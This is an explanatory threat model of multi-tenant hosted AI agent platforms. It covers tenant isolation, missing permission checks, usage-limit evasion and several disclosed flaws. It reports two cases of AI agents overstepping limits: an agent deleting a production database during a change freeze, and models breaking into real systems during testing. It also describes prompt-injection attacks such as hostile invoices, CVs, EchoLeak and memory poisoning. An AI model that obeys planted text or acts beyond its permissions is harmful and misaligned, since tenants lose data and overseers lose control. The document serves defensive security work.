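# Data theft and usage-limit evasion on hosted AI agent platforms: a threat model for services that many customers share

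## What is a hosted agent platform, and what do its customers share?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model work through a task in steps. The model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next request. A *hosted agent platform* is a service that runs agents for its customers on the provider's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) announced one such service, in which a developer specifies a task, a model, some tools and a place to run code, then starts the agent with a single call. Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell similar services with different designs. Levi's *Managed Agent Platforms* (2026) compared the public documentation of three vendors and found that Anthropic's controls focus on the running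 session and its sandbox, those of OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents on who in an organisation may build and invoke an agent, and Google's on which resources a registered agent may contact.

Each of these services has many customers on the same systems. A *tenant* is one customer, a person or an organisation, whose data and agents must stay separate from those of every other customer. *Tenant isolation* is the set of controls that stop one tenant from reading, changing or disturbing what belongs to another, and anything that gets past them is *cross-tenant*. According to AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies*, a 2020 guide for companies that sell software as an online service, any crossing between tenants could damage the business beyond recovery.

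### One request, from sign-in to bill

Switchyard is a hypothetical platform with two tenants. Tenant A is an accounting firm whose agent reads emailed invoices and enters them in the firm's books. Tenant B is a recruitment agency whose agent reads CVs and drafts replies to candidates. An employee of Tenant A asks the firm's agent to process the week's invoices.

Her request first reaches the sign-in service, where two checks begin. *Authentication* establishes who is asking, which here tells Switchyard that she is an employee of A. *Authorization* determines what she may see or do, and should refuse her if she asks for B's candidate list. A and B use the same sign-in service but have separate accounts in it. In the pattern that AWS describes, a successful sign-in returns the user's tenant and the policies that apply to it, and every later component uses that context to limit what it opens.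 Much of the platform's isolation therefore depends on the request carrying the correct label, "tenant A". *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the guidance for AWS's agent service, warns that one way of calling the service accepts a user identifier as plain text, with no check by an identity provider. AWS advises customers to take that value from the verified sign-in, because a signed-in user could otherwise pose as someone else.

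The *agent loop*, which vendors often call the harness, is the program that sends context to the model, receives its tool requests and carries them out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post of April 2026, explains why the loop now usually runs separately from the code it controls. Anthropic at first put the loop, the session's history and the agent's working files in one container, so the whole session was lost if the container failed. The company then moved the history into a log separate from the loop and the working files. Any new copy of the loop can now resume a session by reading its log. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a similar design, in which OpenAI runs the loop and maintains the session, and an environment for running code is optional. On Switchyard, A and B share one pool of loop processes but have separate session logs. A session identifier selects the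 log, so if there is no further check, anyone who presents B's identifier gets B's conversation.

The loop reaches the model through a model gateway, a relay for all model calls. hi120ki's *Agent Platform Security Checklist* recommends using such a relay to record prompts, responses and *model tokens*, the units of text in which providers count and price a language model's use. Switchyard's tenants share the gateway, the models behind it and Switchyard's own account with the model provider. Only the tenant label on each call separates A's traffic from B's.

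Suppose the model's output now requests a short script to total the invoices. The script runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for the agent's code and file operations. This is the part of the path where customers are most separated. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, each session gets a fresh Linux container, even when many sessions use the same configuration. OpenAI also gives each session its own workspace. AWS goes further and runs every session in its own *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, according to its *Use isolated sessions for agents*. By default, AWS shuts the microVM down after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total, and it wipes the memory. A and B still share physical machines, and the kind of sandbox determines how well the separation holds against hostile code.

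*Egress* is any path by which data can leave the sandbox. If B's sandbox can contact any address on the internet, B's candidate files can be sent anywhere. A's sandbox can contact only the firm's bookkeeping service, so its data has far fewer ways out. OpenAI allows outbound connections unless the customer turns them off or inherits a stricter template. Anthropic tells customers to use a short list of permitted hosts unless the agent must reach sites that can't be listed in advance. In July 2026 Levi pointed out that Anthropic's list did not cover the agent's web search and web page tools, which run on Anthropic's servers and not in the sandbox. Anthropic's current documentation applies the list to both tools.

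To read the firm's email, A's agent needs a *connector*, a link that lets an agent act in an outside service such as email or a code repository. The connector needs an *access token*, a string that proves its holder may use a service. Switchyard keeps these tokens in its *vault*, along with customers' passwords and keys. All tenants share the vault service but have separate entries. In Anthropic's arrangement, a proxy fetches the credential and makes the outside call, which keeps the credential out of both the loop and the sandbox. *Least privilege* is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. A's agent should be able to read one mailbox and write to one ledger, and no part of Switchyard that serves A's request should hold a credential that also opens B's mailbox.

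The agent also has to remember that one supplier always invoices in euros. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one way to do this with a memory store, a collection of text documents that appears as a folder inside the sandbox. Changes to it persist after the session ends. A customer can keep one store per user, or attach a single read-only store of reference material to many sessions. Switchyard also has a document store, which holds A's uploaded ledgers and B's uploaded CVs in one searchable index and keeps them apart by marking each entry with its owner.

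Every step leaves a *trace*, a record of the messages and tool calls. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as an append-only log of "every model call, tool call, and result", complete enough to reconstruct the whole run. Anthropic keeps these transcripts until the customer deletes them. Traces need more care than operational records usually get, because they hold a second copy of almost everything sensitive from the earlier steps, including the invoice text and the email bodies. A trace viewer that opens the wrong session would show B's CVs to A's staff without anyone accessing B's sandbox.

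The last part of the platform is the *meter*, which counts use and charges it to an account. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists two charges for its hosted agents: the normal price of the model tokens, plus $0.08 for each hour a session runs. A half-hour session on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $0.40 for input, $0.10 for output and $0.04 for running time, or $0.54 in total. A and B share the meter but have separate balances. The meter depends on the same label as everything else, so if a call from A carries B's label, B is charged for it.

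Real platforms often have a second layer of tenants. Suppose that Switchyard rents its agent loop and sandboxes from a large vendor. The vendor then treats Switchyard as a single customer, and A and B are two of Switchyard's users. AWS states that it does not enforce which user owns which session, and that the customer's backend must do so. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends one vault per end user, but anyone with an API key for the workspace can reference any vault in it. The vendor isolates Switchyard from its other customers, but Switchyard has to build the isolation between A and B.

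### Three tenancy arrangements, and why providers share

A provider can run one set of systems for all its customers and label each item with its tenant, which AWS calls the pool model. On Switchyard, this would mean one table holding invoices and CVs in adjacent rows, each with a tenant identifier, and a filter on that identifier in every query. According to Microsoft's *Tenancy models for a multitenant solution*, separation in a shared deployment typically relies on application code and that identifier, so one forgotten filter is enough to break it. AWS considers it unrealistic to expect developers never to forget the filter, and argues that a common mechanism outside the individual developer's control should enforce the separation.

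The silo model, at the other end, gives A and B each their own copy of the stack. A coding mistake in A's copy cannot reach B's data, and a heavy job from B cannot slow A down. However, the silos AWS describes still share a common layer for identity, metering, deployment and operations, so two steps of the request path, sign-in and the meter, remain shared even in the most separated arrangement.

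AWS calls the arrangement between these two the bridge, with some parts shared and others separate. AWS's *The bridge model* gives the example of a common web tier in front of separate application servers and storage for each tenant. Switchyard instead gives each session its own sandbox and uses shared systems for nearly everything else. A provider can also vary the arrangement by customer. Microsoft suggests shared resources for customers on a trial and dedicated ones for those who pay more, and AWS observes that some companies leave the dedicated option off their price lists so that few customers choose it.

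Cost is the reason for that reluctance. If one tenant needs a given amount of infrastructure, Microsoft reckons that 100 separate tenants probably need 100 times as much. Separate systems also stand idle for part of the day, while a shared pool grows and shrinks with the combined load. They take more staff time too. AWS judges that a provider may manage 20 separate accounts well enough, but that a thousand would start to slow it down. With agents, speed is a further incentive to share. When Anthropic gave every session its own container, each session had to wait the full start-up time, even if it never ran any code. After the company moved the agent loop out of the containers and started them only on demand, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60 per cent, and the wait at the 95th percentile by more than 90 per cent.

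Sharing is therefore normal and does not in itself imply negligence. AWS says that policies applied at run time can isolate tenants on shared resources, and that separate hardware is only one way to isolate them. Nor is separate hardware always sufficient. AWS gives the example of a cloud function that serves one tenant at a time but has permissions covering all of them, so it can still open another tenant's data. Switchyard could make the same error by giving A a private sandbox with a key to the common document store.

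### What an agent adds to ordinary shared software

Nearly all of this applies to any online service with more than one customer. Three things are specific to agents, or at least much more pronounced in them.

An agent runs code nobody reviewed in advance. In an ordinary accounting service, a customer can use only the features the service's developers built. On Switchyard, a customer's agent writes new programs during the session and runs them on Switchyard's machines. In *The Untrusted Tenant*, Zenla and Huang treat a language model's output as untrusted data, so acting on it amounts to running untrusted code. They conclude that platforms should treat the agent itself as an untrusted tenant. Zenla is the chief technology officer of a company that sells sandboxing, and the argument suits its product, but the argument doesn't depend on a customer being malicious. In their example, a coding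 agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes, with no attacker involved.

An agent also holds its user's credentials, or can cause something else to use them. In Anthropic's early design, generated code ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic notes that the attacker could then use the tokens to open new sessions without the original restrictions. On AWS's service, any code inside the microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's role, and AWS tells customers to scope that role tightly. Sources disagree on how far tight scoping suffices. Zenla and Huang treat least privilege as the primary control, with credentials that cover one task and expire with the session. Anthropic calls narrow scoping an obvious mitigation, but says it rests on a guess about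 what a model cannot do with a limited token, and that the guess gets worse as models improve. It prefers to keep the token out of the sandbox's reach altogether. The two measures are easy to combine, and Switchyard should use both.

Finally, an agent reads text written by strangers. That text may hide instructions, called a *prompt injection*, that the agent follows as if its user had given them. A supplier's invoice could include a line telling A's agent to forward the firm's correspondence, and any CV that B's agent opens could carry a similar instruction. An agent that obeys is an example of an older problem, the *confused deputy*, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Switchyard's document search could also become a confused deputy if it had rights to every tenant's files and fetched B's CVs because a request from A's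 agent named them.

Human approval of each action gives limited protection. Zenla and Huang argue that agents act too fast and too often for a reviewer to inspect every step. Some actions also run without approval by default. Levi found that OpenAI's Workspace Agents ask before they change anything in a connected app, but Anthropic lets shell commands in its sandboxes run without approval unless the customer changes the setting. Anthropic's documentation warns customers that "Model behavior is not a security control", so security depends on the components around the model.

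A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where one side must check what the other side sends rather than rely on it. The edge of A's sandbox is a trust boundary, so Switchyard has to treat whatever A's code sends across it as possibly false, including any claim to be B. A hostile invoice that takes over A's agent harms A first. It can reach B only if a component outside the sandbox accepts the claim to be B, or if the sandbox itself fails.

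## Who attacks such a platform, and what are they after?

Some attackers have no account on Switchyard, like the supplier who sent the hostile invoice. Others have one, and a few start from inside software that Switchyard depends on. A *threat model* is a written account of what is worth attacking in a system, who might attack it, where they start and which control guards against them. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat model for agents from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), starts from four questions: what the system is, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. Switchyard's request path answers the first question. Answering the second requires a list of assets and a list of attackers.

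### What is worth taking

The open guide *Threat model*, a defensive catalogue of the ways agents fail, advises teams to start with what the system can affect. Its list of assets includes data, credentials, financial transactions and audit evidence. On a platform like Switchyard, the obvious asset is other tenants' content: A's ledgers, B's CVs, and the copies of both in memory and traces. Theft is not the only danger, because someone who could write to B's memory store might change how B's agent treats candidates without ever reading a CV.

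Stored credentials are often more valuable to an attacker than the content of any one session. An access token for a mailbox gives access to years of correspondence held outside Switchyard, and it keeps working after Switchyard fixes the flaw that exposed it. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in misconfigured cloud storage and keeps access until somebody revokes or replaces it.

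The next target is the provider's code and prompts: the agent loop, the standing instructions to the model and the descriptions of its tools. Their value is easy to overrate. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security-testing vendor, reports that the current OWASP list for language-model applications advises developers to assume that users can discover all such hidden text. Exposure can be anywhere from harmless to critical, depending on the contents. A leaked prompt does Switchyard little harm unless it contains a password or a rule that nothing else enforces.

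Paid computing is also an asset, although it contains no confidential data. Switchyard pays its vendors for every model token and every hour of running time, whether or not it can bill a customer. If a half-hour session costs $0.54, as in the earlier example, a thousand sessions on free allowances cost Switchyard $540 and bring in no revenue.

The last asset is availability, which is easier to disrupt when customers share a platform. A and B use the same account with the model provider, so a flood of calls from A can leave B's agent waiting. OWASP describes a version of this in which an attacker triggers so many external calls that the system uses up its quota, which locks out legitimate users and raises costs.

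### Six attackers and where they start

In the table, a *usage ceiling* is any rate limit, credit balance, quota or spending cap that limits a customer's use.

| Actor | Entry point | Boundary crossed | Asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious paying user | Own account and the requests it sends | Between two tenants, where the server skips a permission check | Other tenants' content |
| Seeker of free use | The sign-up page and its free allowance | Between an account and its usage ceiling | Paid computing |
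| Malicious customer | Own account, and code in own sandbox | The sandbox's edge, then the line between tenants | Content, credentials, provider's code, availability |
| Outsider who plants text | An email, document or web page that an agent will read | Between data and instructions, inside the victim's agent | The victim's content and connected services |
| Thief with a stolen account | The victim's password, session or key | Sign-in | Whatever the account can reach, including its paid use |
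| Compromised supplier | A library, tool or update that the platform trusts | Between the provider and its supplier | Potentially every asset, for all tenants at once |

The curious user has no plan. Sood describes someone who signs up for a business service and notices within a couple of hours that the server accepts a tenant identifier as part of a request. The person changes it and sees other companies' data. The server authenticates the user correctly but never checks whether that customer may see the record. Sood's employer, CodeAnt AI, sells tools for finding such flaws. DifyTap, a disclosed case of a missing permission check, belongs in this row. After finding such a flaw, the user may report it, forget it or download everything, and Switchyard cannot tell which from the first request.

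Some attackers want a working agent at Switchyard's expense. They may open one trial account after another, or share a single subscription among many users, which is known as account pooling. Even flawless tenant isolation doesn't prevent this, because they don't read other customers' files. Switchyard loses money directly, and honest customers later get slower service or tighter usage limits.

A malicious customer opens an account to get a sandbox, where the platform will run whatever code they bring. From there, the customer can try to break out of the sandbox or attack the services it has to connect to, such as the gateway, the document search or the proxy in front of the vault. This is the only actor in the table with a realistic route from an ordinary account to nearly every asset.

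An outside attacker needs only the victim's email address. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk about OWASP's agent work, includes an example based on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with instructions hidden in the thread. When the recipient later asks the assistant for a summary, it sends earlier correspondence and attachments out of the organisation, without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot used the victim's own permissions, so a permission check would have found nothing wrong. The attack worked because the assistant obeyed text it should only have read, and no server enforces that distinction.

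Switchyard cannot distinguish a thief who has a recruiter's password from a legitimate user at Tenant B. The isolation between Tenants A and B still works, but it doesn't protect B from this thief. The damage depends on how much that one account can open and how quickly someone notices and cancels its sessions. The thief may instead want only the credit balance; the OWASP text that Invicti quotes lists stolen credentials as one way to run up expensive computation at almost no cost to the attacker. OWASP's guide to agent threats extends impersonation to the theft of an agent's own permanent identity. Whoever holds that identity can call the underlying services directly and bypass the restrictions built into the conversation.

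A compromised supplier starts inside the platform's trust boundary. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) surveys the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. It describes developers who publish a useful tool and alter it after installation so that it steals data, and attackers who tamper with installers or updates. If one of Switchyard's shared loop processes loaded such a component, the component would run with the loop's rights for both A and B, and the tenant label would not restrict it.

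Gaire and colleagues also list insiders. An employee of A who uses an over-permitted tool to read the firm's payroll is misusing access within one tenant. Switchyard's isolation does not apply there, so A's own permissions have to prevent it. An agent can also cross a boundary without a malicious user. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reported that the models got into real systems during an exercise they had been told was offline.

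### Why the attacker is already a customer

Suppose anyone with an email address can open a Switchyard account and try it for free. Sign-in then doesn't keep attackers out, because it proves only that they own the account they just opened. The checks after sign-in must provide all the protection for B's files. An attacker can also study the service at leisure, with legitimate access to every screen and request, and if Switchyard closes the account, they can open another.

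Designers of platforms with open registration therefore usually start by assuming that the attacker is already a customer. This is a design rule, not an estimate of how many customers are hostile. It applies whether or not Sood is right in also claiming that most breaches of shared business software happen this way. In a pooled system, one hostile account among a hundred thousand is enough to cause a breach if a permission check is missing on a path that all of them can use.

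Under this assumption, hard-to-guess identifiers are no substitute for a permission check, since customers see identifiers in shared links, exported files and error messages. Code that runs in the customer's browser cannot enforce anything, because the customer controls the browser. Even when a request arrives with a valid session, Switchyard's server should check every time that the requested item belongs to the tenant who signed in.

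Selling only under contract to vetted companies reduces the number of hostile customers and gives the provider someone to sue, but it does not remove the threat. Someone who steals a vetted customer's password, or takes over its agent through a malicious invoice, starts from the same position as a hostile customer. Payment cards and identity checks make a second account harder to get, which matters a great deal against free riders, but they don't limit what either account can reach. Zenla and Huang's advice to treat the agent itself as an untrusted tenant leads to the same design.

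### Attacks on the platform, attacks on the agent

One of the two threats to Tenant B is an attack on the platform, in which someone exploits a mistake in Switchyard's own code or configuration, such as a document search that returns B's CVs to A. B's agent is not involved and may not even be running. Only Switchyard can fix the mistake, and B can do nothing except leave.

An attack on B's agent may succeed even when Switchyard's code works as designed. A candidate sends a CV with hidden instructions, and B's agent reads it and forwards the candidate list through B's email connector. The request carries B's genuine label and access token. B can reduce the harm in advance by giving the agent fewer rights and fewer places to send data, if Switchyard offers those settings.

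The kinds need different repairs, so a defender should record which one occurred. They can also combine, in either order. Suppose the hostile CV gets B's agent to run a program. The candidate, who never signed up, now has code in a Switchyard sandbox, which is where the malicious customer started. If the sandbox fails, or another component accepts a false label, an attack that affected only B becomes a cross-tenant breach.

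An attack can also run in the reverse order, starting with a platform flaw and ending with an agent. If Switchyard checks who may read a memory store but not who may write to one, a malicious customer cannot see B's notes but can add one. B's agent will read that note as its own memory and act on it with access to B's mailbox. OWASP's entry on memory poisoning covers shared memory through which one user can affect others. In its example, an attacker plants a false refund policy that other customer-service agents then apply. A missing write check on anything an agent reads therefore deserves about the same urgency as a missing read check, though a reviewer might rate it as minor because it doesn't expose existing notes.

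A leaked credential can also turn an agent into a confused deputy. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful token for a company's code repositories. During a handoff, the token passes to a second agent that should have had few rights. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public or delete it, and the request succeeds only because the agent inherited the token.

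### What the published threat lists cover

The seventeen agent threats in OWASP's guide fit the lower rows of the table well. They include memory poisoning, tool misuse, excess privilege, impersonation and compromised suppliers. The guide deliberately leaves general flaws in software interfaces to other OWASP lists, so someone who reads only that guide could miss the threat of a missing permission check on an ordinary record. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 after work by more than 100 contributors, is a shorter, ranked list of similar threats. *OWASP ASI06*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, places leakage between tenants through a shared search index under the list's sixth risk, memory and context poisoning.

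Long before agents, OWASP's *Cloud-10 Multi Tenancy and Physical Security*, now archived, warned that customers on shared machines depend far more on logical segregation, meaning software that keeps them apart. A team building a hosted agent platform has to combine this older material with the lists of agent risks itself. Threat models for agents can easily leave out the separation between customers. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* draws trust boundaries between an agent and people, other agents, tools and the systems that deploy it, but none between customers. That may be reasonable for a company governing its own agents, but a provider using the model for a shared platform would have to add a boundary between customers, which is the most important one there.

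The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contributes mainly on models and agents. OWASP refers readers to a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and to a NIST article on agent hijacking, the result of a successful prompt injection. This material belongs in the outsider's row. NIST also hosted Sotiropoulos's talk, but the talk is OWASP's material, not a NIST standard. NIST's lead on adversarial AI sits on the expert board that reviews OWASP's agent work.

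Neither of OWASP's agent lists has an entry for a customer who gets more use than they paid for. The closest is Resource Overload, the fourth of the seventeen threats, in which an attacker exhausts computing power or memory to slow a service down or break it. A free rider wants the service to keep working while they avoid paying for some of their use. OWASP's suggested remedies for overload include quotas and rate limits, which the free rider tries to evade. A team working down the list would confirm that each account has a quota but not check how many accounts one person can open. Microsoft's model has the same gap, since it covers cost only in the form of expensive loops and runaway agents.

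The 2026 list for language-model applications comes closer. OWASP (2026) based it partly on records of real incidents, and according to Invicti, the risk called Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. The entry now focuses on cost and on attackers who can trigger expensive computation for almost nothing. It recommends spending caps and controls that count model tokens as well as requests. These would slow a free rider, but the entry still describes an attacker who runs up the victim's bill, and a cap on each account does little against a person with fifty accounts.

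Incident data are unlikely to correct the omission soon. The corpus held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP gave it a quarter of the weight in its ranking and gave the rest to a vote of practitioners. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on the incident record alone. OWASP attributes that to effective defence. That may be right, but these databases catalogue flaws in products and may never record an agent that followed instructions in a malicious invoice. They also won't record a thousand trial accounts that each stayed within their limit. A provider has to add this kind of usage-limit evasion to its own threat model, with the meter as the point of attack and its billing records as the evidence.

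## How does a missing permission check expose another customer's data?

Suppose a recruiter at Tenant B uploads a candidate's CV, and Switchyard files it under an identifier, a long string of letters and digits. When the recruiter opens the CV, her browser sends that identifier to Switchyard's server, which returns the matching document. An accountant at Tenant A then signs in to his own account and sends the same identifier. The server should refuse him, but if it checks only that he has signed in, it sends him the CV.

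Security engineers call this flaw *broken object-level authorization*. The server returns an object by its identifier without checking that the requester may see it. An object is any single item the platform stores, such as a document, a conversation, an agent or a setting. The flaw can also affect changes, so the accountant might be able to overwrite or delete the CV. OWASP ranked this flaw first in its 2023 list of risks for software interfaces.

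The mistake is easy to make because Switchyard can check sign-in once, where all requests arrive, but must check ownership in every operation that accepts an identifier. Ownership varies from object to object, so a single check at the entrance can't cover it. If one of 300 such operations lacks the check, it exposes every tenant's objects of that kind. Ordinary testing rarely finds the gap, because a developer who opens her own documents while signed in to her own account gets the right result whether or not the check exists.

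### Why an unguessable identifier is not a permission

Developers sometimes leave out the ownership check because they think nobody could guess the identifier. Guessing is indeed impractical with the usual kind, a random UUID, which contains 122 random bits and so has about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. If Switchyard held a billion documents and an attacker tried a billion identifiers every second, finding a document would take about 5.3 × 10²⁷ tries on average, or roughly 170 billion years.

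Attackers can get identifiers in other ways, though. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) lists several for files that users upload to Dify, a platform for building AI applications: a separate flaw, a foothold on another machine in the same network, or a victim's browser history. It also notes that Dify keeps file contents outside its database. A thief who could read only the database would get the files' identifiers but not their contents. If a permission check were missing, the thief could use those identifiers to fetch the files.

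An identifier is also harder to manage than a password or an access token. It doesn't expire, and the owner can't cancel it without breaking every legitimate reference to the document. Suppose a recruiter takes a list of identifiers when she leaves B, then opens her own free Switchyard account. Even though B has closed her old account, she can still read the files if the server requires only a sign-in.

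Some services deliberately offer links that open a document for anyone who has them. This is reasonable if the link contains a secret that expires, that the owner can cancel, and that is separate from the document's permanent identifier.

### DifyTap: four flaws in one platform

Companies use Dify to build chatbots and agents by arranging blocks on a screen. They can run the software on their own servers or use Dify's cloud service, which many customers share and anyone can join for free. More than a million applications run on the platform, and Shani and Zaban found tens of thousands of installations reachable from the internet. The two researchers work for Zafran, which sells vulnerability-management software, and their article promotes one of its products, but Dify's fixes and the public vulnerability records support their technical findings.

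In June 2026, Shani and Zaban published four flaws under the name DifyTap. Each has a number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of disclosed flaws. Severity is scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Three of the four flaws could affect other customers of the cloud service. If a company runs the software on its own server, the harm stays within that company, although Shani and Zaban note that such installations often hold especially sensitive data.

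A developer on Dify can have an application's traces, including messages and responses, sent to an outside monitoring service by entering the details of an account there. In CVE-2026-41947, Dify's server checked that whoever changed the trace settings had a developer account, but not that the application belonged to that person's tenant. An attacker could therefore have another customer's traces sent to the attacker's own monitoring account without needing to open that customer's stored data.

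An attacker therefore needed a developer account, which the cloud service gave to anyone who signed up, and the application's internal identifier, which Dify's server sent to every visitor. With these, the attacker could attach their own monitoring account to a stranger's application, and Dify would send them a copy of each new conversation while the setting remained in place. The flaw affected any application the attacker could open as a visitor, including every public one.

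On Switchyard, the accountant at A would change one setting on B's agent and from then on receive every exchange between B's recruiters and that agent. A security review that covered only who could read B's traces would find nothing wrong, because the missing check is on changing settings, as in the earlier example of agent memory.

Shani and Zaban score the flaw at 9.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-41947* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, scores it at 9.3 under a newer version of CVSS. Zafran's opening summary presents the attack as possible without authentication, but its technical section and OSV's entry both describe an attack that requires a developer account. OSV adds that free registration makes such an account trivial to get, so the requirement hardly matters on the cloud service. It matters a good deal on a private installation, where an administrator decides who gets an account.

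**The internal plugin service.** CVE-2026-41948 has the highest score of the four, 9.4. Plugins add functions such as web search or Slack messages to a Dify application, and one internal service runs them for all tenants. Customers cannot contact that service directly. Dify's public server forwards their requests and adds to the internal address a tenant identifier that determines whose plugins the service uses. The internal service relies on the public server to check that identifier.

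One public operation fetched a plugin's icon by inserting the file name from the user's request into an internal address, without checking that it was only a file name. A specially written name could redirect the request to a different internal operation, a flaw called *path traversal*. The operation for removing an installation task had the same flaw. The icon operation also required no sign-in and accepted any tenant identifier the caller supplied. The public server therefore forwarded strangers' requests with its own authority, making it a *confused deputy*.

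The practical damage was smaller than one would expect from the score. An attacker could see replies only to simple requests sent through the icon operation, and could send requests through the removal operation but not see the replies. Most internal operations were therefore out of reach, and the flaw mainly exposed performance data. Shani and Zaban nevertheless call it a fundamental architectural flaw, because any operation that Dify later added or changed could have become a serious security hole. They are right about the design, but an operator choosing which of the four to fix first would have done better to start with the trace settings, despite the lower score.

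CVE-2026-41949 and CVE-2026-41950 are both ways around Dify's protection for uploaded files. Dify gave any user who could see a conversation a cryptographically signed link to each file in it, which expired after five minutes by default. The link also included a value meant to make it work only once, but the server did not enforce this. Permission to open a file followed from permission to read the conversation, so any operation that reached the file without going through the conversation bypassed the check.

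Document preview was one of these operations. When developers on Dify build a searchable collection from uploaded documents, the preview shows them the first 3,000 characters of a document. The server checked only that the identifier it received referred to a document, so anyone with a developer account could read the opening of any tenant's document if they had its identifier. That opening is around 500 words, enough for most of a short CV.

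Users could also access a file by attaching it to a chat message. The server checked that the file belonged to the same tenant as the chatbot, but not that the sender was allowed to access it. Someone could therefore attach another user's file by its identifier and ask the chatbot to repeat the contents. Nothing in the conversation would look improper, because the platform itself had given the model the file.

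This last flaw doesn't cross between Dify's tenants, but it can still expose one customer's data to another. If a company runs its customer-support chatbot on Dify, all of its customers are users within one tenant. Switchyard would be in the same position if it rented its agent loop from a vendor that treated it as a single customer. If the vendor checked only the tenant, the accountant at A could read B's files, because both count as users of Switchyard. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* rates both file flaws as high severity.

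The preview also had a problem that no permission check would have solved. Until 21 December 2025, it opened PDFs with an old version of PDFium, Chromium's PDF component, which contained a memory flaw that had been public since June 2024. An attacker could upload a malicious PDF and preview it without exceeding their permissions. Shani and Zaban recommend regular updates and sandboxing this kind of file processing.

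Dify version 1.14.2, released on 19 May 2026, closed the trace flaw, according to OSV. Shani and Zaban call it a partial fix and advise anyone still running it to add firewall rules against the plugin flaw. Version 1.15.0 completed the repair on 25 June, a little over six months after the researchers' first report on 14 December 2025. SecurityWeek names 1.14.2 with firewall rules as the remedy, so an operator who followed its advice should still move to 1.15.0 or later.

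### Incomplete checks on other platforms

PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, divides its platform's customers into workspaces, and each request names one. According to GCVE's public vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-47399* (2026), the server checked that the caller belonged to the named workspace, but then fetched the requested object by its identifier alone, without checking that the object was in that workspace. A member of workspace A could therefore name A in the request, pass the check, and supply the identifier of an agent in workspace B, which the server would fetch.

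The same pattern ran through the operations for agents, projects, issues and comments, and it allowed changes and deletions as well as reads. The flaw scored 8.8, and version 0.1.4 fixed it. A code reviewer could easily have missed it because each operation began with a permission check. OSV and GCVE list the Dify trace flaw and the PraisonAI flaw under the same entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", where the key is the identifier that the user sends.

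Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating faults in cloud systems, had a gap one step earlier, at its gateway. The gateway checked that a caller held a valid access token but not that the caller belonged to the tenant whose agent they wanted to reach. Someone with a token from one organisation could therefore get information from another organisation's agent. The service handles tens of thousands of investigations a week, according to a Microsoft employee who writes as sanchitmehta (2026).

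Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates this flaw, CVE-2026-32173, as Critical, with a score of 8.6. The score assumes that an attacker starts with no privileges and can read confidential data but cannot change anything. Microsoft credits Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave with finding the flaw and reports no known exploitation. It had already fixed its own servers when it published the advisory in April 2026, so customers had nothing to install.

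Microsoft classes the flaw as improper authentication, but in the terms of the sign-in example it looks more like an authorization failure, because the gateway treated a valid token, which showed that the caller was genuine, as permission to access the tenant's data. The affected component was a hub built on SignalR, Microsoft's software for sending live updates to connected users. The server may check permission only when a live connection opens, so a wrong decision then applies to everything it sends afterwards. A second authorization flaw in the same product became public in August 2026. *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), a computer-support firm's notice that relays Microsoft's advisory, describes a missing check that let someone with legitimate access gain further rights.

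Asana, which sells project-management software, had a similar problem. In May 2025 it released a Model Context Protocol server that let customers use other companies' AI assistants to work with their projects. Its developer documentation, *MCP Server*, warned that the server was an experimental beta. On 4 June the company found a bug that could have exposed one organisation's information to the server's users in other organisations, and took the server offline.

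Asana's bug was live for about five weeks from the release on 1 May, but the security company UpGuard (2025) found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana's notice to customers, which UpGuard quotes, refers to information that the bug "could have potentially exposed" and attributes the bug to a mistake in Asana's own code, not an attack. Asana offered customers logs so that they could check for themselves. Press summaries make the exposure sound more certain. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes the platform as leaking data for a month.

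The notice, as UpGuard quotes it, doesn't identify the faulty check. Lee Neely, an editor at the security-training organisation SANS (2025), blamed incomplete access control that let users reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. If he is right, the server checked whether a user could read tasks but not whose tasks they were. Neely is an outsider, but his explanation fits Asana's statement that exposure stayed within each user's permissions.

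Asana's public updates were less informative than its notice. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status messages, shows "maintenance" as the only explanation from 5 June until 16 June, when Asana first mentioned a bug in those messages and also wrote to affected customers. The server came back on 17 June. Asana reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect deliberately, and asked customers to delete any information that wasn't theirs.

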